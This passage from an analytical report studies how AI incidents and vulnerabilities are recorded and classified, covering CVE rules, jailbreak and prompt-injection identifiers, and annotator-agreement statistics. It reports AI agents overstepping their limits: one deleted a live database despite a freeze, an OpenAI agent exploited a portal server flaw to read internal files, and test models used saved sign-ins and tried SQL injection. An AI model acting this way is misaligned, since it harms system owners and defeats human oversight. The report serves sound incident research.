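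In another test, the researchers returned to the harmful step in 208 sessions, changed one thing and let the same model choose again. In 53 sessions, a warning about the hazard at least halved the rate of harm, whether it came early or late, which suggests that the agent had not seen the danger. Better information might have been enough in these sessions, and a human operator would have needed it too. In 42 others, the agent went ahead almost every time, even with a warning directly before the step. The model's behaviour looks like the main problem in these sessions, nearly all of which involved Gemini or DeepSeek.

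In the real Replit deletion, both causes were probably necessary. A separate database would have saved the live records, and so would an operator who respected the freeze. This conclusion depends on comparing the agent with a careful operator. Prisma's experience suggests that a hurried or inexperienced operator might have run much the same command, and a classifier who compared the agent with that operator could reasonably call the deletion an older software fault.

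### The Medicare portal

The Australian case shows how much a classification can depend on the technical account of an incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal.

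The public learned in September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it, that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

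A day later, Martin (2026) gave a different explanation in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, after examining archived copies of the portal's code. The copies showed that the site itself sent visitors to an address that required no login. The internal file names the government mentioned may have been in the same public code, and the files the agent supposedly wrote to the server may have been charts that the portal produced on request. If this is right, a careful human researcher could have reached the same address, and the only fault would be a badly configured website.

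In an email that later became public, OpenAI told the government agency that runs the portal about something more serious. The model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, and to create a small test file. The agency's security team confirmed that there was a vulnerability. A careful person looking for spending figures would not have exploited it, so on this account the incident required both the flaw and the agent's behaviour.

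The email is the better evidence, since OpenAI had the agent's records and little reason to exaggerate the breach. Martin's findings may still explain how the agent reached the reporting page without logging in. Martin also reports an analysis by Transluce, a research laboratory, which found agents trying SQL injection and command injection on other websites during routine data retrieval. That makes it more plausible that the agent exploited a server flaw. The failed attempt at the health institute works as a rough control, because the agent seems to have been just as willing to overstep there but apparently found no usable weakness.

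ROGUE-AI replicates the case with a different method of entry: the agent's browser has a saved sign-in that opens a restricted area of a portal. The five models entered this area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 30 control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, the only model that ever stayed out, entered in 21 of 30 repeat sessions. This is strong evidence that current models will use access that their task doesn't require. But OpenAI's email describes an attack that needed no sign-in, so the replication can't show how often a model would discover and exploit a server flaw. Wang and colleagues cite a news story from September 24, when neither OpenAI nor the government had explained the attack method.

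### When the first account is wrong

First accounts of agent incidents often contain errors. Wang and colleagues' system compared the 253 records with the most detailed sources it could open, confirming 168 and correcting 76, or 30%. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. Most corrections changed a number, a date or the name of a model, which would rarely affect the classification. The comparison may miss more important errors, though, because the most detailed source is often a statement by the company involved.

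Reports of even well-documented cases can contain errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its monitor, gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for counting the deletion as an incident, although Lemkin recovered the data.

One of the two contradicted records concerns a Swedish television competition, *The Challenge Sverige*. Five weeks before the planned premiere, the finished season disappeared from the production company's server. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted everything. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, though its headline still attributes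 the deletion to the agent. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that TV4's newsroom at first repeated the AI story, and that the programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later said it was not true.

Wang and colleagues say that people caused the deletion and that a headline wrongly blamed an agent. They may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than their account suggests. In Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, Lindqvist does not entirely rule out that AI was involved. "The human factor" could also describe an employee who gave an agent too much access, and then both accounts would be partly true. Everyone agrees that the backup failed, which is an older kind of fault regardless of who or what deleted the files. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so a careful register would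 list the failed backup as a cause and mark the agent's role as disputed.

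## Which AI problems receive a public record

The deleted season of *The Challenge Sverige* will probably never appear in a vulnerability database, because nobody has reported a flaw in a particular product. Studies that count AI vulnerabilities rely heavily on CVE records and on databases that overlap with them. The rules for what these databases accept therefore affect the counts before any annotator applies the necessity test.

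### What a flaw needs to get an identifier

The CVE Program's current rules took effect on August 25, 2026. An organisation authorised to issue identifiers, called an assigner, should issue one if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is public or soon will be, and the case falls within its agreed scope. The record must name at least one affected product, link to a public source, and give the type or cause of the flaw, although an assigner that can't yet determine the type or cause may add it later.

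A deserialization bug fits these requirements easily. For example, versions 5.3.1 to 5.4.2 of the image-generation program InvokeAI could run malicious code hidden in a model file when someone installed the model, according to vuln.today (2025), a site that tracks CVE entries. Users can check their version number against the record to see whether they need to act.

If a user jailbreaks a chatbot into writing a fraudulent email, the jailbreak might meet the official definition of a vulnerability, which includes behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. But a vulnerability should also have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a system less available, and this user has gained only an email. The jailbreak would also be awkward to record, because it may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the company may change the model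 every day without giving users a version number.

Another rule makes it even harder for most jailbreaks to receive a record. Under this rule, assigners should not normally treat bypassing an inherently imperfect defence as a vulnerability. The exceptions include defences that are fundamentally ineffective and those with a specific implementation flaw. In the CVE Program's 2024 version of the rule, the example of an exception was a product that failed to detect a particular pattern it explicitly claimed to detect, so a vendor's claims used to matter more. Neither version mentions jailbreaks, but training a model to refuse certain requests is clearly an imperfect defence. A critic could argue that it is fundamentally ineffective, in which case every jailbreak would qualify for an exception.

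A defence against prompt injection can have an ordinary bug. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-60086* (2026) describes one in PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents. Before version 4.6.78, its filter blocked a planted instruction only if at least three families of detector recognised it, so an attack that triggered only one or two got through. The flaw was in how this particular filter worked, so a new version could correct it.

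Prompt injection can also receive a public identifier when it bypasses an application's access controls. GCVE records an identifier for a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue. CIRCL lists another for a flaw in an Amazon package of tools for agents, which Amazon fixed in version 0.8.5. Both records list the application or package rather than the model that followed the attacker's instructions.

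The table applies the current rules to these and some earlier cases. The InvokeAI and GitLab cases have identifiers. The other verdicts are interpretations of the rules, and an assigner could reasonably disagree with them.

| Problem | Identifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model file in InvokeAI | Yes | The product, versions and mistake are all clear |
| Prompt injection that exposes a private GitLab issue | Yes | An attacker gains access to data |
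| Jailbreak that produces a forbidden answer | Usually not | The user gains no access, and the defence is imperfect by nature |
| Model with a deliberately planted backdoor | Possibly | Assigners may accept products that someone has modified to be malicious |
| Replit's single database for testing and live data | Possibly | Assigners should accept insecure default settings |
| SQL injection in Lilli | Probably not | McKinsey built Lilli for its own staff, and products that were never publicly available should not get identifiers |

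The Lilli case shows that the rules also exclude some older software faults. Assigners aren't allowed to refuse a case solely because of the type of technology, and they should issue an identifier if they can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort. Most jailbreaks don't receive an identifier because they tend not to meet criteria that apply to all software.

### The working group's playbook

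Assigners have wanted more specific guidance for some time. In spring 2024, members of the CVE Program's board held a workshop on examples of AI "vulnerabilities" and tried to decide which ones deserved the name. By August, an informal group was working on the subject and the programme had published a first blog post. CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) list four topics that the group was considering:

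- flaws in AI tools, which the group thought straightforward
- poor output from an AI product
- a model used outside the field it was trained for, such as a medical model applied to business
- services that change so often that nobody can say which version is affected

The second and third of these are hardly security questions by the usual definition, which suggests how unsettled the subject was. The group's status was also unsettled, because the board was supposed to vote on new working groups and had not voted on this one. Board members pointed this out and asked for a charter.

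In January 2025 the group was drafting a document for the board to review, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The document became a "playbook" for deciding which AI problems should get identifiers. In April the CVE Program reported that the group planned to review a first draft on May 12, together with a proposal to add AI tags to records. Later minutes give July 7 as the date for the first draft. The tags could have spared researchers such as Ma and colleagues much of their labelling by hand.

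The CVE Program's board discussed a draft on October 1, 2025. The draft covered problems such as unsafe deserialization of models and prompt injection. According to the program's minutes, the group stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves. Board members had not decided whether to publish the draft as a white paper or a blog post.

The group does not appear to have published the playbook since. The CVE Program's notes on a July 2026 forum about AI and vulnerability discovery do not mention it, and the list of changes in the August 2026 rules contains nothing specific to AI. The lack of news is only weak evidence that work has stopped, because the CVE Program's administrators complained in November 2025 that working groups were not consistently sending in updates.

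Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, reports that the group proposed dividing prompt injection cases into two kinds. Under the proposal, a case would generally not receive an identifier if an attacker merely gets past a detector, but it could if the result is a familiar security weakness, such as exposure of personal data. The GitLab record and the current rule on imperfect defences are both consistent with this division.

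In the meantime assigners have to use their own judgment, and they disagree. In January 2026 the board reviewed a dispute over a reported problem that a vendor did not consider a vulnerability. Another assigner did, and eventually published a record. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) do not name the companies or indicate whether AI was involved, but the same disagreement could easily arise over a model's behaviour.

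### Should a model have its own identifiers?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE identifiers exist to help people find and repair particular flaws. For any problem with a model, it proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it.

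NVIDIA nearly always answers no to both. Someone who copies a model by sending it many queries, or gets it to repeat private training data, receives the kind of output the model was built to produce. The same is true of someone who alters a picture of a stop sign so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. On this view, the application is at fault for allowing unlimited queries or failing to check inputs and outputs. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the program is at fault for passing on an attacker's commands.

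NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model with a backdoor that someone planted by poisoning the training data. In that case, the compromised weights are a particular file that users can identify and replace. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and models come from will often work better than an identifier.

The comparison with SQL injection is the weakest part of this argument. It is fair to blame a programmer for not using parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, but as David C points out, developers have no equally complete remedy for prompt injection.

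One CVE rule depends on this difference. It applies to products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each vulnerable product gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. An assigner who agreed with NVIDIA would therefore give each application that lets a model obey planted text its own identifier, while one who agreed with David C might issue a single identifier for the models' inability to tell instructions from data. The same problem could add dozens of records to a count or only one. Assigners who are unsure should issue separate identifiers, so in practice the rule favours NVIDIA's approach.

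NVIDIA's claim that these weaknesses belong to all models is also only partly right. Wang and colleagues found that planted instructions led some models to cause harm far more often than others. A company choosing a model would want to know that, but a CVE record can't show a difference in rates because it can only list a version as affected, unaffected or unknown. A published test result would be more useful, so this objection weakens NVIDIA's premise more than its conclusion.

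Bieringer and colleagues, by contrast, argue that established disclosure methods do not suit AI security, and they propose a separate way of reporting AI security incidents. According to Keller, conventional reporting relies on a clear root cause, steps that reproduce the problem, a list of affected versions and a vendor who can issue a fix. With a model, the same prompt may give different results, and the cause of a problem may lie in the weights, the data, the tools or the settings. Keller adds that without a common register, researchers describe the same problem under different names, and defenders can't easily match the reports.

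The existing system has arguably adapted more than this suggests. Keller writes that prompt injection typically gets no identifier, but GitLab, Amazon and Microsoft have issued identifiers for it. The programme has a tag for flaws in services that exist only on a vendor's servers. Its rules also let assigners recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change. If a consensus forms around something that merely resembles a vulnerability, the programme must consider changing the rules.

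A separate register would also have problems. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, from a community that organises public tests of AI systems, describes a proposal to reuse the CVE process for machine learning flaws with as few changes as possible. Its author acknowledges that the process was mostly untested. It would need a way to decide when two flaws are the same. For conventional software, assigners ask whether developers could fix one flaw without fixing the other. This is hard to answer for two jailbreaks with different wording, because one round of training may remove both or only one, and nobody can tell which by reading the weights.

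NVIDIA is probably right about identifiers meant to show people what to patch. But if assigners follow its advice, CVE records can't also be used to measure how often models fail. Most people who disagree with NVIDIA want another register, which would leave the CVE count just as incomplete.

### What AI vendors agree to consider

The programme lets the assigner with the most appropriate scope decide first, and this is often the product's maker. A vendor's own policy on what it accepts therefore filters out many problems before assigners can disagree about them.

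The study of these policies, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, covers 264 AI vendors. It found that the policies usually accept data poisoning and model extraction but often exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The vendors' usual reason is the one in the title. If a product is meant to write whatever the user asks for, some users will ask for harmful things, and a vendor may see that as a matter for its usage policy.

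A vendor can accept a report of an AI problem without the problem receiving a public record. For example, many vendors want reports of model extraction, but NVIDIA thinks it should not lead to an identifier for the model. OpenAI's safety bounty programme could also pay for a report that never appears in a vulnerability database.

A vendor's refusal to issue an identifier isn't always final. If a vulnerability is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, one of the organisations that supervise assigners must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If it does, another assigner issues the identifier. This protects researchers when a vendor ignores an obvious bug. It helps less with a jailbreak, because the supervising organisation would apply the same rules about security impact and imperfect defences.

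The study also compared the policies with recorded AI incidents and found that the policies had lagged behind. Part of this gap is probably unavoidable, because disclosure policies are for people who find a way to attack a product, and most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected had no attacker. A customer whose agent has deleted a database is more likely to complain to customer support, or in public, than to file a vulnerability report.

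### How missing records change a proportion

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) asks whether the CVE programme is ready to capture AI-related vulnerabilities, and sorts five years of CVE records into three groups, including one for attacks on AI. Even accurate sorting can't recover problems that have no record because assigners or vendors turned them away, so any share computed from the records leaves them out.

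The size of the effect depends on how often each kind of problem gets a record. Let *p* be the true share of AI-specific failures among all the problems people find, *a* the chance that an AI-specific failure gets a record, and *b* the same chance for an older software fault. The share among the records is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

As an invented example, suppose that people find 100 problems of each kind, and that 20 of the AI-specific failures and 80 of the older faults get records. AI-specific failures are then half of the problems but only 20% of the records. Nobody knows the real values of *a* and *b*, because no public list shows which problems assigners and vendors have refused.

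For open-source AI software, the chance that an AI-specific failure gets a public record (*a*) is very likely lower than the chance that an older kind of fault does (*b*), since the CVE system was designed to record older faults in public libraries. The comparison is less clear for products that companies build for their own use. Neither Lilli's SQL injection nor a jailbreak of Lilli would probably get a CVE identifier, so both chances may be close to zero.

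### Older faults that AI tools find

While these rules keep many AI-specific failures out of the records, AI tools are adding older software faults to them. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, counted 1,061 found with AI assistance in the first half of 2026. It confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%.

The total number of CVE records is growing quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites security researcher Jerry Gamblin, who counted an average of 174 new records a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025. He forecast 70,135 new records for all of 2026, compared with 48,171 in 2025.

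AI-assisted discoveries with a known finder can explain only a little of this. The 1,061 such discoveries are just over 3% of the about 31,500 records that a rate of 174 a day would have produced in the first half of the year. The real contribution is probably larger, because researchers don't have to disclose that they used AI. But Gamblin also told the July 2026 forum that more organisations now issue identifiers, which would raise the count even if nobody used AI to look for bugs.

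Forum participants described a much larger change in the reports they receive before anyone issues an identifier. Some said reports had increased at least tenfold, with many duplicates and false positives. Ben Edwards, another speaker, pointed out that a discovery becomes a CVE record only after people have reviewed it and coordinated with those affected. Backlogs in this work may be limiting the number of records for now. MITRE (2026), which issues identifiers when no other assigner is responsible, attributes the year's difficulties largely to AI's expanded capabilities.

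The programme has also drawn up a six-month pilot in which leading AI companies could issue identifiers for flaws they find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires them to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and assign a CWE weakness class. They may not issue an identifier if the product's maker is authorised to issue identifiers. Otherwise, they must contact the maker and may publish after 72 hours if nobody else has. An AI company could therefore produce many records of older kinds of software fault in other companies' products, while most jailbreaks of its own models would still get no record.

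In the invented example, if AI tools found another 80 older faults in the same products and all of them got records, the AI-specific share would fall from 20% to 11%. The added faults would have been there all along, and the models would be just as easy to manipulate as before. A falling share of AI-specific failures could therefore result from better bug-hunting, and wouldn't show that the models had become safer.

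The number of records is a poor guide to danger for the same reason. Several forum speakers warned that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers use. VulnCheck's 14 exploited cases fit that pattern, although attackers had had only a few months to use the newly public flaws.

### Incidents that stay private

Companies also investigate incidents without publishing the results. CVE records can't be used to count these incidents, because under the CVE rules an identifier is only for a vulnerability that is or will be public. Incident databases that depend on news reports will miss them too.

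Some of these cases become public late. A count that ended in August 2026 would have missed the Medicare breach, because the public learned of it only in September. Even now, a CVE record could describe only the server's flaw. The agent's behavior in exploiting that flaw would probably not qualify for an identifier, because OpenAI had not released the agent.

In other cases, such as the Binance theft, part of the cause of a public incident remains undisclosed. Binance may eventually explain what was wrong with its internal AI tool, but even a full explanation would be unlikely to lead to a CVE record because the tool was apparently never available to the public.

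It is hard to say which way private incidents bias the proportions. Companies have reason to hide both stolen passwords and misbehaving agents. Older faults may be easier to keep quiet, since a company can close an open login page without telling anyone, while a chatbot's users can post its mistakes online. But when an agent damages only its owner's files, as in many of the accidents Wang and colleagues collected, the owner may be the only person who knows.

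## How labelling errors distort the count

Even when an AI problem has a public record, someone has to find the record and decide whether it describes an AI-specific failure. People and programs make mistakes at both steps. AI-specific failures are rare in most databases, so mislabelling even a small share of the other records can produce more false cases than real ones.

### Records that only mention AI

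Researchers usually find AI records by keyword search, which also returns unrelated records. The search terms in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* included product names such as "chroma" and "claude". About 12% of the matching advisories were for packages with little connection to LLMs, such as Wasmtime, which runs compiled programs in isolation. The study's totals by weakness class still include these advisories.

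*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Lambros and Wilson, compares OWASP's ranking of LLM risks with incident records. Lambros and Wilson both help to lead the ranking project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP release. They searched CVE, GitHub's database and OSV for AI-related keywords, and added entries from AIAAIC, a repository of AI harms and controversies. Of the 6,639 records they labelled, 2,394 (36%) fitted none of their 20 categories. Many of these involved AI but no LLM, such as facial recognition that misidentified people. Some AIAAIC entries are even less relevant. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to the inclusion of one about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre.

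Ma and colleagues searched more narrowly, but most of what they found still had nothing to do with LLMs. The obvious remedy is to read every record. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* reviewed 597 vulnerabilities and kept the 529 that were relevant and detailed enough to analyse.

Irrelevant records are mostly older software faults, so leaving them in lowers the AI-specific share. A search can also miss an advisory that doesn't use the expected words, and reading the search results carefully won't recover it.

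### Reports too thin to show a cause

Outsiders rarely learn exactly why an AI system failed. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) therefore have annotators mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if they think it is only more likely than not. Annotators also link each label to passages in the reports and write down their reasoning.

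The annotators start with the system's purpose, which is nearly always clear from the reports. They then look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose. For a mistranslation, they would look at how other translation systems had gone wrong. They use these incidents and their own expertise to infer what technology was probably involved, and then the likely technical causes of the failure.

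In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the labels were marked "known" and 51.32% "potential". These figures make the causes look better established than they were, because they include the labels for purpose. If all the purpose labels were known, only about 39% of the labels for technologies and causes were known. An early mistake could also spread, because annotators use old labels as a guide to new ones. But readers who distrust the inferences can discard every label marked "potential". According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database hosts this scheme and several others, but nobody had applied any of them to the whole database by July 2026.

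More detail can change a classification. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two car crashes that a database might file under the same harm and technical cause, although different events on the road set them off. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt agent incidents, eleven of the replications in which their main models did no harm needed a product detail that the reports had left out. In four prompt-injection attacks, for example, the product's interface loaded an image in the agent's reply, and loading it sent the data to the attacker without a click.

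That missing detail was an ordinary weakness in the interface, so an annotator who relied on the report might have recorded only prompt injection. Security advisories, by contrast, often leave out the model. Incomplete reports can therefore bias a count in either direction, depending on who wrote them.

### Categories that overlap

A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits three of Lambros and Wilson's categories: misinformation, weaponised abuse of an LLM, and bypassing safety measures through images or sound. Their classifier had trouble separating prompt injection from the exposure of hidden context, because attackers often expose a system's instructions to write a better injection. If annotators must choose one category for an incident like these, which count goes up depends on their habits.

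A tie-break rule makes labelling consistent, but it can favour one kind of cause. When two root causes fit, Wang and colleagues choose the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. That rule suits a study of agents' decisions, but in a survey of AI-specific failures it would draw attention away from the surrounding software. Labelling by the last cause would draw attention towards that software.

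Single labels also lose a lot of information. Wang and colleagues replayed 208 harmful sessions and identified at least one cause in 118, including 62 with several causes.

### Annotators who disagree

Two annotators may agree often simply because one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each annotator used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

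Wang and colleagues had a language model relabel the 72 incidents that harmed someone in practice, without showing it the existing labels. The model's labels matched the existing ones in 66 incidents (92%) on whether there was an attacker, and in 55 (76%) on the root cause. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was similar for both, at 0.68 for the attacker and 0.70 for the root cause. Chance alone would produce agreement on the attacker in about 74% of incidents, because most had no attacker, but on the root cause in about 21%, because there were many possible causes.

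The same effect probably explains why the GitHub advisory study reports two very different agreement figures for its two annotators, a kappa of 0.76 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. Rare labels affect AC1 less than kappa. With ten possible risks for each of 100 advisories, the annotators could have applied 1,000 labels, but the final data contain only 136. Much of their agreement was therefore that a risk did not apply.

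Kappa figures from different studies are only roughly comparable because the labels, records and annotators differ. The table includes *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), in which engineers sorted failures of a service that runs AI models.

| Study | Question | Annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* | Which OWASP risks apply? | Two researchers | 0.76 |
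| Wang and colleagues | What kind of adversary, if any? | Two language models | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues | Did the agent's decision cause the harm? | Two language models | 0.65 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Which of four root causes? | Engineers | 0.89 |

The lowest figure is for the question closest to the necessity test. Wang and colleagues also used that label to decide which incidents to study further, so errors in it affected their later counts. Labellers seem to agree more easily on what happened than on why. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern for incidents involving children, with acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on how the AI had failed.

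The engineers are an exception, perhaps because they had only four causes to choose from and had refined their rules on a pilot sample. They presumably also knew the service well. But their figure comes from only 31 incidents and has a 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.00.

Some studies report no agreement figure. Ma and colleagues don't say how often their five annotators agreed before discussing the cases. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) had a second person review all 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*, but deliberately gave no kappa because the reviewer could see the first person's labels.

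### Language models as annotators

When several language models are used as annotators, they often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so using more capable models doesn't remove the problem.

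Researchers can also get different results by changing the model or the wording of the prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from social science. In 94.4% of the cases where no real effect existed, some combination of model and prompt made one appear. A survey that uses a language model to label incidents should therefore settle on a model and prompt before anyone sees the totals.

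### Why a rare class is easy to overcount

Suppose that a database has 10,000 records, of which 200 describe AI-specific failures. A classifier, which may be a person or a program, flags the records it considers AI-specific. Three measures describe how well it does:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that it flags.
- Specificity is the share of all other records that it correctly leaves unflagged.
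- Precision is the share of flagged records that are true cases.

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the results are as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Everything else | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The classifier finds 180 of the 200 true cases, but it also wrongly flags 294 of the other 9,800 records, or 3%. Its precision is therefore only 38% (180 of 474 flagged records), and the survey would report a share of 4.74% when the true share is 2%.

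Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can undo this error. The observed share is made up of correctly flagged cases and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

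In the example, this gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174 / 0.87 = 0.02, the correct 2%.

The correction may hardly matter for a common class. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it in a survey of security flaws in skills, the add-ons that give agents new abilities. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, and the correction raised the share of vulnerable skills only from 26.1% to 26.5% because the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancelled out. But if the same classifier had flagged 5% of the skills, the corrected share would have been negative.

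The estimated share of a rare class depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. If the specificity in the example were 96%, the same 474 flagged records would imply a true share of 0.9%. At 98%, they would imply 3.1%. Even if researchers checked 1,000 irrelevant records by hand, they would know the specificity only to within about one percentage point. Sensitivity also takes a lot of work to measure, because researchers have to look for missed cases among the unflagged records, and in the example they would find about one in every 500.

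Maugeri used language models to sort about 128,000 CVE records, and the models marked about 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. If the models had wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant records, more than 1,200 of those 2,000 would be false positives. The real error rate may be much lower, but a classifier for this job needs a specificity well above 99%.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, considers the corrected count meaningless for classes that make up around one record in a thousand, unless specificity is almost perfect. The study applied its correction only to the reports that a first search had picked out, about 78% of which were true cases. A survey of AI failures could do the same, but would still have to estimate how many cases the first search missed.

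The correction also assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate everywhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calls this assumption plausible but untested for its own data. The assumption is doubtful for a mixture of advisories and news stories, because the two describe failures so differently.

### An audit of 6,639 labels

Lambros and Wilson tried to measure and correct such errors across 20 categories. Three language models voted on each of the 6,639 records. One reviewer then checked 1,200 of them, labelling each from its text alone before looking at the models' votes and making a final decision.

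The classifier's labels were correct 93% of the time for prompt injection and for supply chain, but only 31% of the time for the exposure of hidden context and 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. About 38% of the checked records belonged in no category.

Lambros and Wilson describe this last group inconsistently. They say that the models could mark a record as out of scope and that this was the consensus label 2,394 times, but later write that the classifier behind the ranking never used that label. If the later description is right, the classifier put every irrelevant record into some category, and the uncorrected counts are far too high.

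To correct the counts, they use a measurement-error model, which treats each count as a noisy reading of an unknown true rate. The basic arithmetic is simple. The number of flagged records times the precision gives the number of correct ones. Dividing by the recall then allows for the cases that the classifier missed:

true count = flagged count × precision / recall

In the earlier example, 474 × 0.38 / 0.90 gives 200. Lambros and Wilson don't know the precision and recall exactly, so their model draws each from a range of plausible values 16,000 times and reports the spread of the results. Many categories could occupy any of ten or more places in the resulting ranking.

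Correcting for low precision should lower a count, and correcting for low recall should raise it. Lambros and Wilson reverse the first of these when they write that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. Elsewhere they correctly describe a downward adjustment for categories with better precision, so the mistake may be only in the explanation.

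Correcting for labelling errors can raise a category's count even when its precision is low, if its recall is lower still. If 100 records are flagged at 13% precision, the corrected count exceeds 100 only when recall is below 13%. Something similar may happen with the 342 records from AIAAIC. Recall there was unmeasured for 16 of the 20 categories, so the model assumes a recall of about 1% and an average precision of 50%. Those assumptions would turn 10 flagged records into 500. The model's wide ranges reflect some of this uncertainty, but such an estimate depends more on the assumptions than on the records.

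The hand-checked labels are uncertain too. The reviewer's first judgment differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, but the final decision overrode that consensus in only 553 of 1,200 (46%). The reviewer therefore adopted the models' view after seeing it in roughly 350 cases or more. The models' labels may have revealed something the reviewer had missed, or they may simply have swayed the reviewer. A second independent reviewer could help to settle this, as Lambros and Wilson acknowledge. Their classification also reproduced only 26% of the existing labels on a separate set of 46 agent incidents.

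Labelling errors distorted the order of the categories less than the counts. Lambros and Wilson report a correlation of 0.918 between the classifier's ranking and the ranking from the reviewer's labels, where 1 would mean identical orders. But a survey of AI-specific failures depends on the proportions, which can be badly wrong even when the order is right.

### A labelling procedure

Kumar and colleagues' registry is a good starting point for a better procedure. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation, may have several causes, and is marked "unknown" where the source is silent. This happens often: for 390 of the 487 records, the sources didn't say whether a safeguard had worked. Combined with Pittaras and McGregor's confidence labels and a separate check for errors, it suggests these steps:

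1. Merge reports of the same event or flaw, and keep a link to the most detailed source.
2. Ask separately whether a model's learned behaviour was necessary, whether an older software fault was necessary, whether there was an attacker and whether anyone was harmed.
3. Answer each question "yes", "no" or "unknown". Quote the passage that supports a "yes" or "no", and mark the answer as known or potential.
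4. List all the causes in order, even if the published totals use only one of them.
5. Have a second person label a random sample without seeing the first labels. Include records that the search or classifier rejected, and publish the agreement on each question before anyone discusses the differences.
6. Estimate sensitivity and specificity from the checked sample, separately for advisories and news stories, and publish both the raw and the corrected shares.

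Three earlier cases show how the answers might look:

| Case | Model's behaviour necessary? | Older fault necessary? | Attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization in Transformers | No, known | Yes, known | None known |
| Replit deletion | Yes, potential | Yes, known | No, known |
| Binance theft | Unknown | Yes, known | Yes, known |

The Replit answer is only "potential" because it depends on what a careful operator would have done, and the Binance answer is "unknown" until the company explains the role of its AI tool.

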